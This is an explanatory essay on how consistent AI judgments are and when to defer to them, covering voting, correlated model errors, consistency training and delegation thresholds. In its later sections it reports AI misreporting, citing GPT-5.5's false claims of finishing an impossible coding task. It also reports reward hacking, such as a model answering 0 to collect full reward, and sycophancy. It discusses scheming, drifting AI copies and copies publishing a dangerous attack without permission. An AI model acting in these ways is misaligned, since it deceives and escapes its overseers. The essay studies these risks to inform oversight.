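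Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that even if a model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised an older Google model's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. A choice between A and B has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken samples agree.

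The mixed case occurs in practice. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of 198 GPQA questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy, compared with a single answer, on 57 per cent of the questions for a Qwen model and 66 per cent for a Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. Both models are weak, and the Llama model barely beat guessing among four options.

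Bahuguna used agreement among samples to decide when to trust the vote, accepting the answer if at least six of the first eight samples matched and taking a full vote otherwise. This saved computing time but didn't improve accuracy. In the group of questions where the Llama model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 29 per cent of the time.

More capable models can have the same problem. In Ding's (2026) *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77 per cent of the tests. Those answers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for its most common answers across all tests, so strong agreement added very little evidence of correctness. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent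 but slightly more accurate. Agreement predicted correctness to some degree for every model, but the link was weak, and these results come from 2025 models on difficult questions.

### Sampling across models, wordings and personas

Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what the tester keeps fixed. When the funder put A at the top of the page, her model picked it 16 times out of 20, and when she put B there, it picked A 2 times out of 10. If she used only one order, the model's tendency to pick the top proposal would look like part of its opinion, and taking more samples would not remove it. If she uses both orders equally, the tendency becomes variation that she can average out. The model then picks A half the time, and its average stated probability for A is 50.5 per cent.

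Opinion fuzzing extends this idea to everything that might sway the verdict. The funder would put the question to several models, in perhaps twenty wordings, and ask them to answer as, say, a security engineer, a sceptic or a generalist. She would then look at the spread of answers as well as the average. If one wording raises every model's estimate by ten points, for example, she can discount that wording. A few hundred short calls cost no more than a few dollars, even with the leading models of late 2025.

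The best evidence for averaging comes from contests in which AI systems forecast events on the prediction site Metaculus. The top entry in the last quarter of 2024 ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. In a survey from that quarter, 76 per cent of the prize winners reported calling a model repeatedly and taking the average or the median, but this figure means little unless we know how many losing entries did the same. An analysis of the contest for the second quarter of 2025 gives better evidence. It found that combining forecasts had the second-largest positive effect on performance.

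These contests are a favourable case for averaging because the entrants gave probabilities, and averaging those can't make the expected squared error worse than that of a forecast picked at random from the set. The evidence covers repeated runs and different models, but not personas. Personas carry a particular risk because the funder chooses them. If half of her characters distrust benchmarks, that choice will move the average against A. A model playing a security engineer may also reproduce a stereotype of how security engineers think.

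### Errors that models share

Sampling across models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, and no overall lean in one direction, averaging them multiplies the squared error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging three models with independent errors multiplies their squared error by 0.33. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. At that correlation, averaging three models multiplies the squared error by 0.85, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could never bring that factor below 0.77.

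Some of this correlation doesn't come from flaws in the models. Two perfect forecasters who both gave 70 per cent to an event would make identical errors whether or not it happened. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, also relies on other people's data. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes" by 7 to 14 points, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

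*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, since they would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Even so, a funder who consults the three best models may get less variety than one who consults three mediocre ones.

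This measure doesn't work for a choice between A and B, because two wrong models always give the same answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would work. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. On a two-option question, that share is 25 per cent (0.16/0.64) for two independent models that are each right 60 per cent of the time, and 100 per cent for two models that always fail together.

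Both measures need an answer key, so the funder can't apply them to her own question. Models may also share an error on questions like hers. In TASTE, seeing the research question seemed to mislead most of the 19 models in the same way, so polling all 19 would not have corrected the mistake.

### More reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning could in principle lower the bias by helping the model notice something it would otherwise miss. It also gives the model more chances to reach different answers in different samples. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, compared these effects on opinion questions about subjects such as free speech, surrogacy and the regulation of AI. They asked ten models each question five times at default settings and scored how closely the answers matched, with 1 meaning identical. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or after reviewing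 their own reasoning.

Reasoning lowered the score in nine of the ten models, by only 0.01 to 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.99 to 0.96, and GPT-4o's from 0.92 to 0.90. At a score of 0.90, two answers typically differ by less than half a step on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Having the models review their reasoning lowered the score further in seven of the ten. Kour and colleagues suggest that reasoning may bring out conflicting considerations, or that different chains of reasoning lead to different answers.

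The review made each of the ten models answer different questions on the same topic slightly more uniformly. But neutral answers also score better on this measure, and most of the models became more neutral after the review. The questions have no right answers, so nobody can tell whether the models' bias fell.

The results are more favourable for questions with right answers. In Ding's experiment, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on GPQA by about seven points, while its agreement with itself stayed at about 80 per cent. Of the answers it gave at least 40 times out of 50, the share that were wrong fell from 39 to 28 per cent. Reasoning therefore removed some of the consistent mistakes, which voting can't do. Fable 5's improvement on TASTE with more reasoning may be similar.

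This seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more random errors. Hägele and colleagues distinguish the length a user asks for from the length a model happens to produce. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Within the same budget, unusually long replies went with higher error-incoherence, and this association was much stronger. The funder can therefore reasonably choose a high reasoning setting for the sake of accuracy, but she should still draw several samples.

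### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also train stability into a model. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so it never directly penalises a model for answering two versions of a question differently. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a second score that depends on several replies at once:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L for its ordinary training score. The term φ is 0 when a group of replies is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For the funder's question, a developer could penalise the model whenever swapping the order of the proposals changed its verdict.

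Training can make a model more consistent. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that writes the same question in two formats and trains the model to make its answer probabilities for the two more alike. This raised Fleiss' kappa by 14.6 per cent relative to the original model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question, without using any correct answers, increased consistency with no loss of answer quality.

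Removing an order effect is an improvement, but a model that always answers A would also satisfy φ perfectly. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this, so they recommend keeping the ordinary training score in the formula. They also consider it an open question when the training makes models more robust and when it makes them harmfully rigid.

The danger is clearest when a developer rewards each sample for matching the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In the mixed case from the voting table, the probability of a correct answer would rise to 1 on the 0.9 questions and fall to 0 on the 0.3 questions. Accuracy would fall from 60 to 50 per cent even though stability would be perfect.

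In practice, the model may learn an even easier way to agree with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to science problems regardless of their content. On a question about dissolving sugar, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on competition mathematics and found that agreement rose faster when the reward was based on voting than when it was based on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

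According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first and make it collapse later. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards based on votes can track rewards based on checked answers. The effect of training on votes depends partly on how often the majority is right to begin with. A developer can find that out for mathematics and stop training before the model collapses, but would have no comparable warning for research proposals.

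Consistency training also affects faults other than inconsistency. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to models with implanted faults. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 111 of 175 comparisons. It reduced sycophancy in only 43 of 174 and made it worse on balance. A developer who used it to make verdicts steadier under pressure from users could therefore make them less steady. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models learn to follow cues less without learning which cues deserve attention. If the same happened with objections, the funder's model might keep its verdict when asked "are you sure?" but also when told that another team had already published Proposal A's results.

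Training a model to give matching verdicts also removes information that voting preserves. After a vote, the funder can still see that the samples split 70 to 30, whereas a trained model gives the same verdict every time even though nobody has resolved the doubt. A developer could avoid some of this by rewarding matching probabilities instead, since a model that says 0.6 every time is both steady and informative, but a model that says 0.5 about everything would earn the same reward.

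Stability then becomes a weaker test. If a model hasn't been trained to be stable, a change of verdict after a swap in order suggests that it detects little difference between the proposals, and a steady verdict is mild evidence that it detects more. Once a developer has rewarded steadiness under swaps, the model will pass that test whether or not it can tell the proposals apart. Checks that the developer didn't train on remain more informative, as Fluri and colleagues' attempt to fix negation suggests. The funder could edit Proposal A so that its attackers reuse last year's published attacks, which defeats the proposal's purpose, and see whether the model's probability for A falls. It would not fall if the model had merely learned to repeat itself.

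## Whether to rely on a stable but mistaken adviser or an unstable one

Training a model to agree with itself can leave it wrong in the same way every time. Anyone who plans to act on a model's judgments without checking them has to consider whether consistent mistakes are worse than mistakes that vary between answers. Some AI safety researchers expect people to rely on unchecked judgments on a very large scale.

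### What advocates of deference ask for

In Redwood Research's essay, full deference means that AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. The essay describes doing this in a hurry as hugely risky, and as the best option only for people who cannot get more time. It mostly sets aside scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, and focuses on what else the AIs would need.

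Above all, the AIs would need good judgment, roughly at the level of top human safety researchers, where feedback is poor or absent, as in conceptual research and strategy. They would also have to sustain that standard through an enormous amount of work. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each doing the equivalent of a decade or two of work by running for months at perhaps fifty times human speed. Over that time the copies could drift from their original aims, become deluded, or form echo chambers that stop them from changing their minds. Redwood Research suggests having the AIs watch each other and stresses avoiding kinds of drift that affect many copies at once.

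Developers would mainly use behavioural tests to decide whether the AIs were ready. They could give the AIs problems from a field that people understand better, such as string theory, test them on smaller pieces of the real work, question them on narrow conceptual problems, or tempt them to cheat. They could also run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the AIs would later have to work. The main obstacle is that in some fields, a project that would take people years to do also takes them years to check.

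Drift over a long project is a form of instability, so Redwood Research already asks for some stability. But its essay also recommends some disagreement. Because human experts disagree about AI risk, it suggests that the AIs combine several epistemic strategies, meaning different starting assumptions and ways of weighing evidence. Redwood guesses that judgment as good as that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, although these four disagree a great deal. The essay doesn't settle what standard of judgment is sufficient or set a figure for how often two copies should reach the same verdict on the same question. Developers would need to run several trials in parallel from the same starting point to measure how often they do, since one long trial is a single sample.

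Bowkis and colleagues explain why steady judgment could be dangerous even if no AI is scheming. They consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about future ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, and the rest may include kinds that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

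Shared mistakes do the most damage when someone combines evidence from several sources. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is safe, all resting on the same assumption about how models behave. If each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. That chance rises to 20 per cent if the whole risk comes from the shared assumption, though a reader sees ten papers that agree in both cases.

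This is an argument about what is likely to happen, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite failures that developers caught in recent models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished an impossible coding task. The kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues fear most would go uncaught, so it would be missing from such figures.

### Two advisers with the same accuracy

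Suppose the funder can consult either of two models, and each picks the better proposal 60 per cent of the time. One, the steady adviser, always gives the same verdict on the same question, so it is right every time on about 60 questions in 100 and wrong every time on the rest. The other, the variable adviser, has a 60 per cent chance of being right each time she asks, whatever the question. Real models fall somewhere in between. If the funder asks each question only once, she has no reason to prefer either adviser.

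Rabanser and colleagues favour the steady adviser. They argue that when two models are equally accurate, developers can target repairs and safeguards at the one that fails on a fixed set of tasks, but not at one that fails on a different set each time. If a tester puts the same 100 questions to both advisers twice, and each gets about 40 wrong each time, the steady adviser will fail on the same questions both times, but only about 16 of the variable adviser's failures will recur. If the steady adviser's failures all concern research into models' internal workings, the funder can ignore its opinion on that subject and trust it on everything else.

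However, the tester needs an answer key, which the funder doesn't have, and the failures need to have something in common. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, her expert friends will also miss the mistakes that survive training, so repetition won't make those mistakes any easier to find.

A steady adviser is also predictable. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Customers would have good reason to complain, and so would grant applicants whose identical proposals got different verdicts. But once applicants discover that a steady adviser favors proposals with a monthly benchmark, every proposal will have one, and the funder will be worse off than if the applicants had been kept guessing.

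The variable adviser's advantage is that the funder can detect its unreliability by repeating a question. If she asks twice, she will see a disagreement 48 per cent of the time, and if she asks five times, 91 per cent. Repeating a question gives her no warning about the steady adviser, which gives the same answer each time, even on the 40 questions it always gets wrong. But the variable adviser disagrees with itself just as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so she learns that it is unreliable without learning which answer to reject.

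People may also ignore the warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers agreed with it in 9 cases and disagreed in 4. One reason people gave for losing confidence was seeing ChatGPT change an answer. But between the two parts of the study, people's confidence changed in 27 of 47 cases while their answers changed in only 3, so a funder who feels less sure of a verdict may still follow it.

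Finally, the variable adviser's errors don't all go in the same direction, so a majority vote across its answers can remove many of them if the adviser is right more often than not, as it is in this example.

### Asking until the answer suits

Another argument for the steady adviser is that nobody can get the answer they want by asking it repeatedly. Suppose that A is the better proposal, but a member of the funder's board prefers B. If the model picks B 40 per cent of the time, he has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one verdict for B in three attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in ten. He can then forward a reply that favours B to the rest of the board, who will read two pages of sensible argument without seeing the replies he discarded. He may do this in good faith, believing that the earlier replies missed the point.

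Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, show how much freedom this kind of selection gives. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as identifying a writer's political stance, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among these models and prompts, a researcher could have found a statistically significant effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and could have reversed the direction of 68.3 per cent of the real effects. Even a researcher with no wish to cheat would have reached a false conclusion on about 31 per cent of the hypotheses with the best models tested.

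These figures come from 2025 models and from statistical tests whose results can change if a few labels do, so they don't measure how easily someone could reverse a verdict on a grant. They do show that stability under resampling offers limited protection against someone who wants a particular answer. If asking again doesn't change the answer, he can reword the question or try another model. If the stable adviser's mistake happens to suit him, he will get the answer he wants the first time he asks.

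A better protection is to settle the procedure before anyone sees an answer. This is harder with a model than with a survey, because a researcher can try out a model privately before committing to a method. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers publish their exact prompts, settings and analysis, and then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

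They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next model 73.9 per cent of the time for the reviews and 72.7 per cent for the diets. Following their own rule, they also tested the first eligible model released after their plan was public. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the last model before then, six did not produce one on the new model.

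Roughly a quarter of the false effects carried over to the next model, and advance commitment would not have exposed those. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the protection came from real differences between models. If every combination produced a false effect 27 per cent of the time by chance, 73 per cent of the false effects found with one model would still not appear with the next.

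The funder can use a simpler version. Before asking anything, she writes down the wording, both orders of the proposals, the number of samples and the rule for combining them. A colleague with no stake in the result then runs the test, and should keep every reply. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites a similar recommendation from Morris, who considers it a serious omission when researchers don't report the prompts that failed to give them what they wanted.

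### A thousand copies and one verdict

The difference between the advisers grows when many copies act on the same verdict. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are each building a defence against prompt injection. Every week, each copy chooses between two tests for its work, one of which is useless. A copy that chooses the useless test loses only that week's work. The model's verdict on which test to use has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

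With the steady adviser, all 1,000 copies choose the same test, so there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them loses the week and a 40 per cent chance that they all do. With the variable adviser, if the copies choose independently, the number that lose the week will nearly always be between 370 and 430. The average is 400 in both cases. If nobody steps in for ten weeks, the copies lose either nothing or 10,000 weeks of work in total with the steady adviser, and close to 4,000 with the variable one.

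Because the choice is reversible, someone who finds out after a week which test works can tell all the copies to use it. The expected loss is then 400 weeks of work with either adviser. But the mistake is easier to find with the variable adviser, because about 600 copies have used one test and 400 the other, and someone can compare their results to see which is better. With the steady adviser, all the copies use the same test, so there is nothing to compare. The person in charge can fix this by ordering 50 copies to use the other test, which wastes 50 weeks of work if the adviser was right but can save about 9,000 if it was wrong.

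The steady adviser does better if the choice differs slightly every week, so that no single instruction covers every case. Its mistakes may then share one cause, which a developer can find and fix. The variable adviser would continue to waste about 400 weeks of work every week.

Now suppose the copies face a single irreversible choice. One of them has discovered a powerful new attack, and they must decide whether it is safe to publish the details. Publishing is not safe, and the verdict again has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The table shows the chance that the attack gets out under three ways of acting on the verdicts.

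| What it takes to publish | Steady adviser, any number of copies | Variable adviser, 5 copies | Variable adviser, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of the copies must say it is safe | 40% | 32% | Less than one in a billion |
| One copy, picked at random, must say it is safe | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Any copy that thinks it is safe can publish | 40% | 92% | Practically 100% |

If any copy can publish without permission, 400 wrong copies are as bad as 1,000, because one is enough. The variable adviser is then the worst possible choice. If publication needs a majority, the other 600 copies always outvote the 400 wrong ones, and the variable adviser is almost perfectly safe. The bottom row also applies to a person who wants to publish and can pick whichever reply he likes, because he needs only one reply in favor.

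These calculations assume that the variable copies make their mistakes independently. Copies with the same training, instructions and reading material probably won't. They may also influence each other, which is why Redwood Research worries about echo chambers. Even a highly variable model can produce a unanimous mistake if one copy writes a plan and the other 999 carry it out, because they all rely on a single random draw. To notice the instability, someone would have to ask for the plan several times before the work begins.

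Which adviser is better depends on whether people can detect an error and undo the decision, how many copies act on the verdict, and who chooses which answer to use. A steady adviser is safer when people can find and correct its mistakes, or when one bad reply is enough to do harm. A variable adviser is safer when a mistake would be hard to see and impossible to undo, but only if it is right more often than wrong and many of its verdicts are combined by a rule that nobody can manipulate. The research that Redwood Research wants to hand over is a hard case on most of these counts because it involves a great many copies, work that people can't easily check and some irreversible decisions.

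The funder may get some of the benefits of both kinds of adviser. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests that developers train several AIs under slightly different conditions and consult them as a "parliament". Each adviser could be steady, so that resampling gains nothing, while disagreements between them would still serve as a warning. Three steady advisers that are each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on 72 per cent of questions, and their majority would be right 65 per cent of the time. But slight differences in training may not produce independent errors. In Spiro's forecasting data, even models from three different companies made very similar errors.

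### Stability as a screen

For someone choosing a model, a stability test is most useful for ruling models out, because passing it doesn't show that a model is good. Suppose that 30 per cent of models are good judges of safety proposals, and that 90 per cent of the good judges and 60 per cent of the poor ones are stable. A model that fails the test then has only a 10 per cent chance of being a good judge. A model that passes has a 39 per cent chance, which is not much better than the 30 per cent chance it had before the test.

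If developers train for stability and nine in ten of the poor judges also pass the stability test, passing leaves the chance that an adviser is a good judge at 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in TASTE, too, stability on resampling was a poor guide to accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game such measures, and they regard reliability as necessary for deployment but not sufficient. One of their own scores shows why. They run each task several times, work out the share p of successful runs, and calculate

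consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 0.04. Screening agents by this score correctly rejects the erratic agent but accepts the one that always fails.

If the model fails the screen, the funder should not rely on its unchecked verdicts in that domain, much as Cooper and colleagues advise against trusting sets of answers that conflict. The failure is weaker evidence about other domains, since a model that gives inconsistent answers about which proposal to fund may still be dependable at finding errors in a budget.

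The funder shouldn't count a flipped choice as a failure if the model's stated probability stays about the same. She should also test the procedure she will use. If she plans to average 25 stated probabilities over both orders, individual replies can vary a good deal as long as a second set of 25 gives about the same average. She can still use an unstable model to suggest objections to each proposal, since variety is an advantage in brainstorming, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

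### Different thresholds for different decisions

There is a mathematical reason to vary the standard with the range of decisions being handed over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when a person should let an AI decide for her. If they share values, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she has total trust in the AI. This means that, for any quantity and any amount, learning that the AI expects the quantity to be at least that amount leads her to expect the same. Almost no adviser deserves total trust. But for a limited range of decisions, she only needs to expect better results than she would get alone, and an AI with obvious faults can meet that standard.

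One of their examples shows how inconsistency can cancel out the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and if she always opens it she gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he then chose as Alice would, she would gain 2.33 on average. But half the time Bob values every outcome at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less, and she can't tell which. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, she gains 1.92 if Bob decides, which is less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

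Herrmann and colleagues assume that the AI has consistent beliefs and preferences, which an unstable model lacks. They acknowledge that real systems may behave differently in different contexts, but think this only makes broad delegation harder to justify. Their result supports what Redwood Research calls partial deference, in which people trust AIs with some tasks and keep control of others.

Models with more freedom to act should also have to be more stable. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a person reviews, with an agent whose output is the final action. Unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be a nuisance in the assistant but unacceptable in the agent. They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency scores an agent must meet before it leaves its trial stage, much as aircraft must be certified before they fly.

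For some decisions, no realistic score would be high enough. If any of 1,000 copies can publish the attack, and the risk of a bad publication must stay below 1 per cent, each copy can be wrong at most about once in 100,000 decisions. To be reasonably confident of that, a tester would need around 300,000 trials without a mistake. It would be far easier to require approval from a majority of the copies, or from a person, before anything is published.

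How good an adviser must be before a funder relies on it also depends on the alternatives. Redwood Research proposes deferring to AI once the best guess is that doing so beats the other available options, and admits that deferring at that point could still be extremely risky if little time is left. TASTE's researchers agreed with each other 53 per cent of the time before discussion. A funder whose own experts agree at that rate can reasonably accept an adviser she would reject if she had a better one.

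### Whether the adviser can still change its mind

A model can pass every stability test by ignoring what people tell it. The steady adviser would then lose its main advantage, because someone who found a mistake could no longer correct it by explaining it. They would have to overrule the model each time or wait for the developer to retrain it. With 1,000 copies acting on the mistake, the wait could do a lot of damage. So the funder's screen should also check that the model changes its view by a warranted amount when given a sound objection.

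Clymer would make this the main aim of training. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, he suggests that developers score AIs on how they revise their beliefs in response to evidence and on whether they identify the important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding answers they already agree with, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how a change in student loans would affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Graders wouldn't need to know the right answer, only to recognise good steps towards it.

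A commenter on the essay objects that the worst research is subtly wrong and so hard to tell apart from good work. Clymer replies that AIs trained to look for subtle problems in their own work will find them to the extent that people do. This is a fair answer for problems that people eventually find, but it doesn't help with the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues, which graders miss every time and may therefore reward.

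Some tests don't rely on graders' opinions. Clymer proposes training an AI on nothing written after 2020, then testing whether it can predict later events and rediscover the main results in several fields. Redwood Research suggests using research that safety organisations never published. A tester could adapt either idea by giving the AI the evidence in the order people found it and checking whether its probabilities move towards what turned out to be true. An adviser that had only learned to repeat itself would fail, as would one that followed whichever argument it had heard last. For the funder, the closest equivalent would be to test the model on old pairs of proposals whose projects have since finished. This would show how the model handles evidence about what works, but not whether it is right about which problems matter most.
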